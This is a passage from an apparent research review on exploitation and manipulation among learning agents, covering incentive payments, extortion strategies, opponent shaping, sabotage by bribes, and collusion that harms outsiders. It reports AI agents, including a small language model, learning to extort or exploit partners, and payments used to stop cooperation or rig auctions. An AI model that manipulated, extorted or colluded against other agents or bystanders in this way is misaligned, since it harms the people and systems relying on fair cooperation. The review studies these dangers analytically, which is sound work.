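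Guo and colleagues came closer to this with a mixed team, in which five different models each controlled one agent. Claude Opus 5.5 took on a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped. Claude's agent noticed that another agent never cleaned, but kept cleaning anyway. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one. Claude earned far less than it had in the all-Claude team, and the models that cleaned least gained most.

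This shows that a cooperative agent can do most of the work of maintaining a shared good, but it doesn't show that Claude would have been better off if it had stopped cleaning. The river might then have filled with waste and left everyone without apples. Claude's return in a team of copies is a demanding baseline, because the copies also clean. A fairer baseline would be its return in a mixed team where it refuses to clean.

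### What makes a split exploitative

Six conditions could plausibly turn a division of labour into exploitation, and of these, fixed roles have the best support. Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents in a version of Escape Room that needs three at the lever. In groups that learned to escape, the same three agents lost 1 point in every episode while the other two gained 10. The researchers then made each agent discount its own gains whenever it had been ahead over past episodes. For one type of inequity-averse learner, this led the agents to share the lever in all eight runs, compared with none before. The worst-off agent's score rose from −1 to about 1.3 points per episode.

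Sharing the role also reduced the collective return from about 17 to about 13, because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. If each agent independently goes to the lever with probability 0.35, exactly three go in about 18 percent of cases, which matches the observed rate. Fixed roles caused the unequal outcome in this game, but they need not do so where payments fully compensate agents for the work.

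In theory, the less an agent would get without the arrangement (its outside option), the less another agent has to pay it. In the Cleanup example above, the lowest payment that leaves the cleaner no worse off is 5, and it would be 0 if independent learners got nothing. This effect is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments varied the outside option while keeping the rest of the game the same.

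Guo and colleagues also ran the mixed team in an orchard game, which offers a suggestive contrast with Cleanup. Apples in the orchard grow back only if agents leave some on the trees. The Claude agent learned that the apples it spared mostly went to others, and it began to eat as fast as they did. Its return fell to the level of the other models, so it was no longer at a disadvantage for being cooperative. It could always eat quickly in the orchard, whereas an agent that stops cleaning in Cleanup may be left with no apples to eat.

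A product is non-excludable if the agents that produce it can't keep others from using it. Cleanup's apples are non-excludable because they go to whoever reaches them first. A cleaner can refuse to do more work, but it can't withhold what it has already produced. This should weaken its bargaining position, but that is a conjecture, because the apples are non-excludable in every Cleanup experiment.

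Mohamed and colleagues' orchard game fits the same pattern. In benevolent groups of seven, one agent ate about 560 of 657 apples and the poorest got less than 1, while the poorest agent in groups of independent learners got 28. The agents that held back left apples for everyone, but one agent took most of them. A direct test would let the producers reserve part of what their work or restraint makes possible.

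With one-way payment, the payer alone sets the price, because a LIO recipient can respond only by slowly changing its behaviour. The price can be too low, as in Escape Room, or too high, as in Cleanup, but none of these experiments shows that letting the recipient negotiate would correct it. One-way payment also isn't necessary for exploitation, since the benevolent groups left agents with nothing when no payments were possible.

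When several agents could pay for the same work, each may wait for another to do it. Suppose a cleaner needs 10 points to start working, and its work would be worth 8 points to each of four harvesters. The work would be worth 32 points to them in total, but a harvester that paid the full 10 alone would lose 2. An LIO agent adjusts its payments to raise its own return from the environment, so it ignores the 24 points that the other three would gain. The cleaner might then be underpaid, or the work might not get done.

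This too is a conjecture, because the LIO experiments in Cleanup had only two agents, and so only one harvester. The five-agent Escape Room of Yang and colleagues had two agents at the door and reached the best collective return. One agent could gain 10 from the prize even if it paid several workers by itself, so waiting for another payer was less of a problem in that game. The published result also doesn't show which of the two agents at the door paid.

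A division of labour can become exploitative without unequal ability, since the sharpest splits occurred between agents that started out identical. Unequal ability also doesn't clearly determine who ends up with the costly role. Mohamed and colleagues made apples worth 2 points instead of 1 to two of five agents, so the group could have earned more by leaving the cleaning to the other three. None of the learners reliably divided the work this way. The two agents ate about as many apples as the rest and ended up with about twice the return.

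In the mixed team of language models, Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the cleaning. It also had the best results when each model played with copies of itself, so being good at the work may make an agent more likely to be left doing it. But Claude Opus 5.5 may also have been more willing to clean, and three versions of the game are too few to separate skill from willingness.

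## What happens when the paying agent learns in a more advanced way than the paid one?

An agent that models how its partner learns should have an advantage over a partner that doesn't. Yang and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma by pairing an LIO agent, which models its partner's learning, with a naive learner, which follows its rewards, including any payments, without modelling how others try to influence its learning. Over 60,000 episodes, the LIO agent learned to defect and the naive learner learned to cooperate in return for payments. Their joint reward was near −3 a round, halfway between the totals for mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

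These outcomes are easier to compare if we add 2 to every payoff, so that mutual defection gives each agent 0. Mutual cooperation then gives each agent 1. If only one agent cooperates, it gets −1 and the defector gets 2. An agent that cooperates still lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

### Is the paid cooperator exploited?

If the LIO agent pays p per round, it gains 2 − p and the cooperator gains p − 1, so the cooperator breaks even at a payment of 1. At first, the cooperator's learning rule protects it from a loss, because it learns to cooperate only if the payment is above 1. It can end up with a loss only if the payment later falls and it is slow to stop cooperating, as happened to the lever agent in Escape Room.

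Paying cost the LIO agent nothing in this game, so it had little reason to cut the payment. The naive learner was therefore probably not exploited in Chelărescu's sense, although the joint reward can't confirm this.

The pair lost the benefit of the LIO agent's own cooperation, which would have cost that agent 1 point and given its partner 2, so together they gained 1 point a round instead of 2. With a payment of 1.5, for example, each gains 0.5, half of what each would gain from mutual cooperation. The naive learner couldn't pay the LIO agent to cooperate, and without such a payment the LIO agent always earns 1 more by defecting. When both agents use LIO, each can pay the other, and both cooperate.

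### Extortion without payments

An agent can also get one-sided cooperation without paying anything. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the endlessly repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between its own average payoff and its opponent's. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* (2013) explains that the player only has to base each move on the outcome of the previous round. Game theorists call these zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate ones enforce

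$$s_X=\chi\,s_Y$$

where s_X and s_Y are the two players' gains over mutual defection and χ is the extortion factor. With a factor of 1, as *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes, the strategy amounts to tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Higher factors give the extortioner a larger share.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an extortioner can enforce a factor of 2 with a simple rule. It cooperates with probability 0.8 if the opponent cooperated in the last round, and defects if the opponent defected. Suppose the opponent cooperates in a share q of all rounds. The extortioner then cooperates in a share 0.8q. It receives 2q and spends 0.8q, a gain of 1.2q. The opponent receives 1.6q and spends q, a gain of 0.6q. The extortioner therefore gains twice as much as the opponent, whatever q is.

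A learner that maximises its own return ends up cooperating every time, because each act of cooperation loses it 1 point but earns it 1.6 on average in the next round. It gains 0.6 a round, while the extortioner gains 1.2. The learner can't increase its own gain without increasing the extortioner's by twice as much. This assumes that there is a next round and that the learner gives it enough weight. In a five-round episode, the learner gets nothing back for cooperating in the last round.

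A stingier extortioner returns cooperation less often. Against a partner that always cooperates, the gains per round are:

| Probability of returning cooperation | Extortioner's gain | Partner's gain | Extortion factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | unlimited |

Below 0.5, the partner would do better by defecting. Chelărescu's measure is 0 for every partner in the table, because none of them does worse than under mutual defection. Extortion is more like selling water to the hiker in the desert, where both sides gain but the terms favour one of them.

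### When people face an extortioner

People can refuse terms that a return-maximising program would accept. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* (2016) reports laboratory experiments in which people played against extortionate or generous computer programs. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and people knew they were playing a computer. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with the extortionate programs as with the generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended with a higher average score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

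The other extortioners did no better than mutual cooperation, so their human partners must have refused to cooperate fairly often. With the factor-2 strategy above, the extortioner's gain falls below 1 once its partner refuses in more than one round in six. Each refusal lowers the partner's gain by 0.6 points and the extortioner's by 1.2.

Refusing to give in can benefit a player in the long run if the extortioner is also learning and responds with better terms. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness and cooperation. But refusing won't change the strategy of a program that can't learn, which may be why people gave in when they knew their opponent was a computer.

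### How learning algorithms discover extortion

Press and Dyson found extortion by algebra, but a learning algorithm can also find it if it takes account of how its partner learns. LOLA, the 2018 algorithm that anticipates an opponent's next learning step, shows how this can begin. An ordinary learner tries to increase its return on the assumption that its partner's policy stays the same. A LOLA agent tries to increase

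$$V^1(\theta^1,\;\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2)$$

which is its return after the partner's policy θ² has changed by one predicted learning step.

Let c be the agent's probability of returning cooperation, and suppose that a naive partner cooperates with probability q. The agent gains (2 − c)q per round, so an ordinary learner always lowers c. The partner gains (2c − 1)q, so one learning step of size β changes q by β(2c − 1). If we leave out a cross term, as LOLA does, a LOLA agent changes c in proportion to

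$$-q+2\beta\,(2-c)$$

The first term reflects what the agent saves by cooperating less, and the second reflects what it gains because a higher c makes the partner's next step more cooperative. If β is 0.1 and c is 0.5, the total is 0.3 − q. The agent becomes more generous if its partner cooperates less than 30 percent of the time, and less generous if the partner cooperates more often. Cutting c below 0.5 would eventually lead the partner to stop cooperating, but an agent that looks only one step ahead can still make that cut.

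*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists this short horizon among LOLA's limitations, along with noisy estimates of higher-order derivatives and the need to know the opponent's learning rule. It also notes LOLA's main success, that two LOLA agents trained against each other learned tit-for-tat.

Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), from 2022, has a longer horizon. It treats a series of episodes as one larger game, in which each move is a choice of policy for the next episode. The partner learns between episodes, and M-FOS learns by trial and error which sequence of policies brings the highest total return. It can therefore accept a loss now for a gain many updates later, and it needn't differentiate through the partner's learning. Chris Lu and colleagues, who designed M-FOS, reported that it learned zero-determinant extortion in the repeated Prisoner's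 Dilemma.

A shaper can also change its strategy as its partner learns. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026), Lee, Wang and colleagues trained a neural network to decide how an agent should update its policy after each 20-round match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agent, DUOS, uses only its own payoffs and the moves it has seen. At first, DUOS and a naive learner each cooperated in about half of the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 percent of rounds and DUOS in 16.4 percent.

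To test whether DUOS's final strategy could explain this, Lee and colleagues reran the matches with DUOS fixed in that strategy from the start. The naive learner then cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. So the way DUOS changed over time produced the cooperation, much as a LIO agent can first give large rewards and then reduce them. An agent with a fixed extortion strategy can't do this, because it has to keep rewarding cooperation.

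### How shapers treat their own kind

Agents that shape naive learners don't automatically cooperate with each other. In Lee and colleagues' tournament, M-FOS came second to last when each method played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. SHAPER, a simplified relative of M-FOS, also did much worse than DUOS. M-FOS and SHAPER had both trained only against naive learners.

They did even worse in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other. A driver that goes straight while the other swerves does best, but both do badly if they crash. SHAPER and M-FOS tended to go straight, and had the two lowest scores when each played a copy of itself. Lee and colleagues suggest that both agents had mainly learned to exploit their opponents.

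A version of M-FOS that also trained against another M-FOS learner came close to mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first match. DUOS cooperated with copies of itself in 93.4 percent of rounds overall and 99.8 percent at the end. But training rewarded each copy with the average of their two returns, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The result is therefore weak evidence that self-interested shapers learn to cooperate.

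### Shaping by actions or by payments

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent gives its partner more for each point it gives up by cooperating than by paying. Cooperating takes 1 point from the agent and gives the partner 2, while a payment of 1 gives the partner only 1. To keep its partner cooperating, an extortioner has to cooperate slightly more than half of the time, so it gains almost 1.5 points. An agent that defects and pays has to hand over slightly more than 1 point, so it gains almost 1. A LIO agent would therefore do better to extort if its payments were deducted in full from its own points. If payments are free, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, it does better to pay, because it keeps the full 2 points it gets from its partner's cooperation.

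Payments can also influence a partner in games where actions can't. In Escape Room, the agent at the door has no move that benefits the agent at the lever, so it can only offer a payment. A payment can also arrive in the same round as the behaviour it rewards, which matters when the partner learns only from its reward in the current round. Extortion through actions alone fails against such a partner, because cooperating always lowers its reward for that round by 1 point.

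Extortion is harder to detect than underpayment. An auditor with access to the payments can add them up and compare them with the cost of the work. But an extortioner makes only ordinary moves, so the auditor has to infer its strategy from them. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2024) points out that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relationship between probabilities. A record of play provides only estimates of those probabilities.

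### One language model shaping another

Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether one language model can shape another through its moves alone. They trained pairs of agents based on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, on three games:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma.** Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1. A lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0.
- **Matching Pennies.** One player wins a point from the other if their coins match, and loses a point if they don't.
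- **Chicken.** Each player gets 2 if both swerve and −5 if neither does. If only one swerves, it gets 1 and the other gets 3.

The naive learner saw the rules and the last round's moves, and updated its policy after every 20-round episode. The shaper also saw a running count of the outcomes. It updated only after a trial of five episodes, so the return it learned from included the effects of its partner's updates. Each trial consisted of five games in parallel, and training lasted 200 to 300 epochs.

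After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives the average reward per round over five training runs, or over ten runs for two naive learners in Chicken.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 and 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | −0.03 and 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 and 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |

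In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper's partner was exploited even by Chelărescu's measure. It received 0.90 less than it would have with another naive learner. With these payoffs, a zero-determinant extortion strategy can get at most about 3.67 while leaving its partner the 1 point it could get from mutual defection. Garcia Segura and colleagues note that the shaper, which got 3.96, did better than any such strategy could.

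The shaper reached this result by first cutting its own cooperation sharply, then holding it at a level that maintained its partner's cooperation, and finally reducing it slowly until it hardly cooperated. The table covers only the end of training, so it leaves out what the partner earned while the shaper still cooperated. It also doesn't show how long the partner would have kept cooperating if both had continued learning.

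The average for Chicken is misleading, because in every run with two naive learners, one learned to swerve and got about 1 while the other went straight and got about 3. The shaper's partner therefore did no worse than the losing player in those runs, and the shaper's advantage was that it always won.

Garcia Segura and colleagues repeated the Prisoner's Dilemma with partners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 or 25 percent of the time. The shaper averaged at least 3.95 against each group, and no group averaged more than 0.07. They also gave an ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode, without training it over whole trials. This learner still ended in mutual defection, so the extra information alone wasn't enough.

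The same method benefited both agents when the shaper's payoffs favoured cooperation. In Stag Hunt, two players get 4 each if both hunt the stag, but a player that hunts it alone gets nothing. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, because in nine runs out of ten both hunted hare, the safe choice. When one player was a shaper, both averaged 3.96. In a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that gave the shaper 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, the shaper averaged 5.88 and its partner 2.86.

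Making the shaper fully altruistic, by rewarding it with the sum of both players' payoffs, worked less well. At the new equilibrium, the shaper cooperated and its partner defected. Cooperating raises the sum by 2 whatever the partner does, so the shaper has no reason to withhold cooperation from a defector.

All these results come from one small model, which chose between two moves and couldn't talk to its partner. Larger models might be better at shaping others or at resisting such shaping, and the ability to negotiate could change the outcome in either direction.

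### Can mutual extortion lead to cooperation?

Two extortioners can't both get what they demand. If each enforces a gain twice as large as the other's, the only solution is for both to gain 0. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning agents can escape this deadlock, because each one's attempts at extortion push the other towards cooperation.

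They used the Prisoner's Dilemma with the shifted payoffs above and games of 100 rounds. Within a game, an agent could adapt by responding to everything that had happened so far, which is called in-context learning. Between games, training changed the agent's network.

Weis and colleagues tested the argument in three steps. First, they trained an agent against many fixed strategies with random probabilities of cooperating. It learned to recognise its opponent's type and choose the most profitable response during the game. Second, they froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it and earned about 0.9 or 1.25 points a round, depending on the learning algorithm. Third, they trained two extortioners against each other, and both became more cooperative.

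The next experiment combined these steps. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent it faced. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other under both learning algorithms.

On an optimistic reading, agents can cooperate without altruism or special methods for shaping others. Agents that adapt to many kinds of partners can be extorted, but so can the agents that try to extort them, and neither can keep a one-sided advantage. Weis and colleagues see this as a practical route to cooperation between language models, because the models already adapt within a conversation and train on varied data.

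Their other results support a more cautious reading, because cooperation depended on a varied set of partners and on uncertainty about which one an agent was facing. Agents ended up defecting against each other when they could see who their opponent was at the start of a game, or when they trained only against another learning agent. With one of the two algorithms, extortioners that had begun to cooperate also sometimes fell back into mutual defection.

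The agents from the mixed training defected often against weaker partners, fixed strategies that didn't reciprocate, even while they were learning to cooperate with one another. DUOS likewise cooperated with copies of itself and exploited the naive learner. Vulnerability to extortion may restrain two agents that can shape each other, but it doesn't protect an agent that can't shape its partner in return.

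## Can payments be used to prevent cooperation?

An agent that underpays its partner still needs its partner to do the work. In two-player Escape Room, the door agent profits only if its partner pulls the lever, so the pair collects its 9 points however little the lever agent receives. But an agent may also profit when others stop working, or when they harm the rest of the group or somebody outside it, and it can use the same payments to encourage that behaviour.

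Suppose someone who gains from a dirty river in Cleanup pays the cleaner 20 points an episode to stay away from it. The cleaner earned about 5 as an independent learner, so it is better off and its exploitation measure is 0. The harvester neither made nor received a payment, yet it has lost its apples. Checking whether recipients are worse off would miss this harm, and if the victim is outside the game, the harm won't appear in any agent's return.

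### Simulated robots that interfere

Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of such interference in *PIMbot*. They put LIO agents into simulated robots and let one robot manipulate the others. They ran the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and three versions of Escape Room 10 times each. The Escape Room versions were ER(2,1), ER(4,2) and ER(4,3), where the second number is the number of agents needed to pull the lever.

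In one method, the manipulating agent ignored the payments it received but kept sending payments by LIO's usual rule. Other agents therefore couldn't pay it to pull the lever, but it could still pay them to do so. It consistently earned more than the other agents in the two Escape Room games for which Nikkhoo and colleagues report results for this method. The group also reached the best collective return sooner, after 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000 in ER(2,1) and after 10,500 instead of 14,000 in ER(4,2), probably because the agents had less to settle about who would go where. Nikkhoo and colleagues don't report how much these times varied between runs.

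Ignoring payments therefore changed who got the prize in Escape Room but didn't reduce the group's total reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the manipulating agent got the maximum reward by defecting against a cooperator, and the pair's combined reward was 1 point per round lower than under mutual cooperation.

Two other methods used no payments. The manipulating agent either stayed at the start or learned to minimise its own reward. Both methods stopped the group from finishing the task in the games that need every agent, ER(2,1) and ER(4,3), but in ER(4,2) the other three agents still finished it.

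The last method is the clearest case of a payment that prevents cooperation. The manipulating agent sent the others a reward of 50 whatever they did, in a game where escaping through the door earns 10. The agents escaped in some of the first 1,800 episodes, while they were exploring, and then their success rate dropped sharply.

### Why would a constant reward stop the work?

Nikkhoo and colleagues attribute the failure to the constant being so much larger than every other reward that all actions seem to earn about the same. The policy gradient is then zero, and the recipient's policy stops changing.

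This explanation doesn't follow from the policy gradient formula. (What follows is an analysis of the published method, and Nikkhoo and colleagues did not test it.) Suppose every episode has the same number of steps. A constant reward C at each step adds an amount b to the return from time t onwards, and b depends only on how many steps are left. Its contribution to the expected gradient at that step is

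$$b\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;=\;b\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;=\;b\,\nabla 1\;=\;0$$

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The constant contributes nothing on average, so the gradient from the door, the lever and the other payments is still there at full size. The expected gradient is what it would have been without the constant, and that is generally not zero.

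The success rate also fits poorly with a frozen policy, because agents that had learned nothing should have kept escaping fairly often. In the original game, two agents choosing at random among the start, the lever and the door have a 2/9 chance per step of being in the right places, so they escape within five steps in about 72 percent of episodes.

Noise is one possible cause. With a return near 250, a plain policy gradient update makes whatever the agent has just done much more probable, and these large updates cancel only on average. A policy could therefore settle on an arbitrary action early and rarely try another. An actor-critic agent should be less affected, because its second network can learn to predict the constant part of the return, which the agent then subtracts.

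Another possible explanation is that, in the original game, an escape ends the five-step episode early. If agents receive the constant C at every step and C is 50, an agent that leaves through the door on the first step gets 10 + 50 = 60, while one that stays for all five steps gets 250, so the better policy is to keep the door shut. An agent whose lever pull would let its partner out at once then loses 1 + 4C = 201 by pulling, instead of 1.

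The payment needn't be large for this. If it is a constant C per step, an agent earns more by staying (5C) than by leaving through the door (10 + C) whenever C is above 2.5. Even at 2 per step, LIO's limit in this game, an agent that pulled the lever on the first step would lose 9 points instead of 1.

Nikkhoo and colleagues don't say when an episode ends in their simulation, so it is unclear whether this effect was present. Running the attack with fixed-length episodes would distinguish between the explanations. If the agents then escaped as often as usual, the early ending caused the earlier failures, and if they still failed, noise would be the more likely cause.

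### Paying others not to explore

Chelărescu had proposed a similar attack in the 2021 review for Harvest, the game in which apples regrow only near other apples. An agent with an unlimited supply of gifts could reward the others for exploring less. They would never learn to gather apples well, and the giver could keep most of the orchard for itself or even strip it bare.

The review classes this as deception, which it says includes hiding one's intentions and convincing others that a poor strategy is in their interest. But the gifts are real, and the recipient is misled only in that it never sees what it gave up.

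This scenario is a proposal, and the review reports no experiments of its own. Chelărescu also raises the possibility of an agent that cooperates to win a partner's trust and betrays it later, when the betrayal does more harm, and of a central planner that hands out rewards its subjects can't refuse. The review does cite an experiment in which an attack on one member of a StarCraft II team cut the team's win rate from 98.9 percent to 0. But the attackers manipulated what that agent observed and didn't pay anyone, so the result shows how much damage one corrupted team member can do but provides little evidence about payments.

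### Why side payments need not lead to cooperation

In the cases so far, one agent sets out to manipulate the rest. Game theorists have also studied what happens when every player can pay every other and all of them understand the game. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who can bargain freely should reach an efficient outcome, one with the largest total to share. If your cooperation is worth more to me than it costs you, I can pay you to cooperate and we both gain.

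*Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2005) examines this argument in a two-stage model. The players first announce binding offers, such as "if you do this and I do that, I will pay you 2". Then they play the game with the payments included. Everybody knows all the payoffs and offers, and making an offer is free.

Their main example is a public good. Two players each decide whether to contribute, at a cost of 5. One contribution is worth 4 to each player, and a second is worth another 3. The table shows the payoffs under three sets of offers, with the first player's payoff listed first.

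| Who contributes | No offers | Each pays 2 for the other's contribution | First player changes its offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1.8, 2.2 |
| First player only | −1, 4 | 1, 2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| Second player only | 4, −1 | 2, 1 | 2.9, 0.1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without offers, neither player contributes. If each promises to pay the other player 2 for contributing, contributing is never the worse choice and both can end up with 2, so Coase's argument seems to work.

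However, the first player can do better by changing its offer. In the last column, it offers to pay the second player 1.1 for every contribution, including the first player's own, while the second player's offer stays at 2. The first player is now worse off if it contributes, whatever the second does. The second player knows this, and contributing alone gives it 0.1 instead of 0. So only the second player contributes, and the first gets 2.9. The total falls from 4 to 3 because each player chooses its offers to increase its own share. The second player could make the same change, so the offers that support cooperation don't last.

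Jackson and Wilkie turn this into a test. A player's solo payoff is the most it could secure if it alone could make offers. With two players, an outcome can last only if each gets at least its solo payoff. In the public goods game, a player can buy the other's contribution for just over 1 and keep nearly 3. The two payoffs total at most 4, so the players can't both get that much, and mutual contribution fails the test.

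In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues used, an agent that defects and pays its partner to cooperate gains at most 1 point, the same as it would from mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation therefore only just passes in that game. The form of the payments may also help. Jackson and Wilkie point out that earlier economic models, which found that offers could support efficient contributions, allowed payments only in proportion to what the other player did. LIO has a similar restriction, because its payments don't depend on the giver's own current action.

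Offers can even destroy cooperation that was stable without them. Jackson and Wilkie describe a game in which two players both get 0 unless they match. They can match on an option that gives them 2 each, one that gives the first player 3 and the second 0, or one that gives the first 0 and the second 3. Matching for 2 each has the largest total and is an equilibrium without payments. But suppose the first player promises to pay the second for choosing the first player's favourite option, with a token amount if they match on it and generous compensation if they don't. The second player is now better off choosing that option whatever the first player does. The first player chooses it too and gets almost 3, while the second gets almost nothing. The second player can make the mirror-image offer, and no pair of definite offers is stable.

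With three or more players, the results are more hopeful. Every equilibrium of the original game survives, and offers can support any outcome that is at least as good for everyone as some equilibrium. A player can bind itself by promising a large sum to each of the others if it misbehaves. If there is only one other player, that player can cancel the promise by offering the money back, but if there are two, either one would have to give back twice what it receives to cancel it. However, the bad equilibria also survive, and groups of players acting together could undo the commitments.

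### Promises that never fall due

The first player never had to pay the compensation it promised in the matching game, because the situation the promise covered never arose. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed a theory of such promises in *K-Implementation* (2004). In their model, an outsider can't change the rules or fine anyone, but the players trust it to pay what it promises.

In their opening example, two agents choose between a fast and a slow service. An agent gets 6 if it is alone on the fast service and 4 if it is alone on the slow one. If both choose the same service, each gets half as much, 3 or 2. The outsider promises the first agent 10 if both choose the fast service, and the second agent 10 if both choose the slow one. The first agent then does better on the fast service whatever the second does, and the second does better on the slow service whatever the first does. They therefore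 choose different services, so the outsider owes neither of them anything.

In general, if the players have finitely many choices, the least it costs to bring about an outcome z is

$$k(z)=\sum_i \max_{x_i}\bigl(U_i(x_i,z_{-i})-U_i(z_i,z_{-i})\bigr)$$

Here U is a player's payoff, and each term is the most that player i could gain by departing from z while the others stick to it. The sum is zero exactly when z is already an equilibrium. In a social dilemma this favours whoever wants cooperation to fail. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an outsider has to pay each player 1 point a round to get mutual cooperation, but nothing to get mutual defection.

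Players defect there even without an outsider, but an outsider can do damage in games where cooperation is also stable. Take Stag Hunt with the earlier payoffs for the stag (4 each together, 0 alone) and a hare that is always worth 1. An outsider promises 3.1 to anyone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag. Against a stag hunter, hare now earns 4.1 and stag earns 4. Against a hare hunter, hare earns 1 and stag earns 0. Both players therefore hunt hare, and the group loses 6 of its 8 points. The outsider pays nothing because nobody hunts stag. Eidenbenz, Oswald and colleagues likewise find in *Manipulation in Games* that a malicious outsider can often cost the players more than it spends. The 2023 paper *Game Manipulators* adds a motive, which is that outsiders can use binding offers to extract fees. The players may then end up with less than in the original game.

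These results assume that players know about the offers and reason about them. A LIO recipient learns only from the payments it receives, so the outsider would have to pay while the recipient explored. If both hunters start by choosing at random, each qualifies for the 3.1 in a quarter of the rounds, which costs the outsider about 1.55 per round. The cost then shrinks as both switch to hare. *Game Redesign in No-regret Game Playing* (2021) covers the general case, in which a designer can alter the players' payoffs before each round. The designer can steer no-regret learners to its target at an average cost that goes to zero, as with the mediator's fading payments. The method works equally well whether the designer is benevolent or wants a harmful outcome.

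### Bribes for decisive votes

When a group decides by voting, a briber can get a harmful decision almost free even if every member opposes it. Dal Bó (2007), in *Bribing Voters*, describes three neighbours who vote on selling their shared green to a developer. Two votes are enough. Let the sale cost each neighbour 10 and bring the developer 5. The developer promises each of them 0.01 for a "yes", plus 10 if that vote turns out to be decisive. A neighbour then faces these payoffs:

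| Other neighbours voting yes | Vote no | Vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −10 | −9.99 |

Voting yes is better by 0.01 in every row, so all three neighbours vote yes and no single vote is decisive. The developer pays 0.03 in total and gains 5, while the neighbours lose 30. Talking beforehand doesn't help them unless they can make binding agreements, since each would still gain by voting yes.

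The scheme fails if the sale needs a unanimous vote, because every yes is then decisive and the developer owes all three neighbours 10. It also depends on rewarding decisive votes differently from other votes. Dal Bó shows that if the developer can pay only for a yes vote, or only for the overall result, it has to spend close to 20, far more than the 5 it gains. The developer must also pay more if voters dislike voting yes whatever the result, perhaps because their constituents are watching. If each voter needs 4 to make up for that, the developer must spend at least 12.

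The same kind of offer could stop a team from working. Suppose four agents are doing a task that needs only two of them, and each gains 5 if it succeeds. A saboteur promises each agent a small sum for stopping, plus 5 if the task would have succeeded had that agent kept working. Stopping is then the better choice whatever the others do. All four stop, and since one agent couldn't have completed the task alone, the saboteur owes only the small sums. In the robot experiments, spare workers protected the group against one idle member, but they wouldn't protect it here. The saboteur would owe each agent the extra 5 only if a single worker could complete the task.

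None of the experiments described here has shown this with LIO agents, and learning agents would again be harder to bribe with promises alone. While some agents are still working, one agent's choice to stop will sometimes decide the outcome, and the saboteur then has to pay the 5.

### When the players gain and outsiders lose

Cooperation among the agents can itself harm others. In one of Jackson and Wilkie's examples, two firms sell the same product and customers buy from the cheaper one. Competition normally drives both profits to zero. Suppose each firm promises to pay its rival half the monopoly profit if it charges less while the rival keeps to the monopoly price. If that profit is 100, a firm that undercuts slightly earns almost 100 and pays 50, which leaves it with slightly less than the 50 it would earn by sharing the market. Both firms keep to the monopoly price, so neither has to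 pay the other. The outcome is efficient in the sense that it maximizes the firms' total profit, but customers pay more than they would under competition.

*Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) reports a similar result for software that bids in auctions. In its model, users give their agents a fixed rule for paying other agents, and the users cover those payments. The agents then learn over many rounds, with no regret in the long run.

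In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If two bidders value the item at 10 and 8 and do not pay each other, both bid their values. The first wins, pays 8 and gains 2. If the first bidder instead pays the second 1 to bid 0, it pays the seller nothing and gains 9 after paying its rival. The second bidder gains 1 instead of 0, and the seller's revenue falls from 8 to 0.

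Kolumbus and colleagues prove that in second-price auctions with any number of bidders, letting the agents play without payments is not an equilibrium, and that payments can bring the seller's revenue close to zero in the long run. In first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, users also have reason to introduce payments if their agents are mean-based learners. With two bidders, the seller's revenue is then low but above zero.

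But they conclude that in games with only two players and nobody else affected, both players do at least as well at an equilibrium of the payment rules as they would without payments. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one player defects and pays the other to cooperate, which is also how a LIO agent and a naive learner ended up. The guarantee applies only at an equilibrium, so it doesn't conflict with the matching game, where no pair of definite offers was an equilibrium. It also doesn't cover a seller, a customer or anyone else who has no part in setting the payments.

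## Which protections have been tried, and what do they cost?

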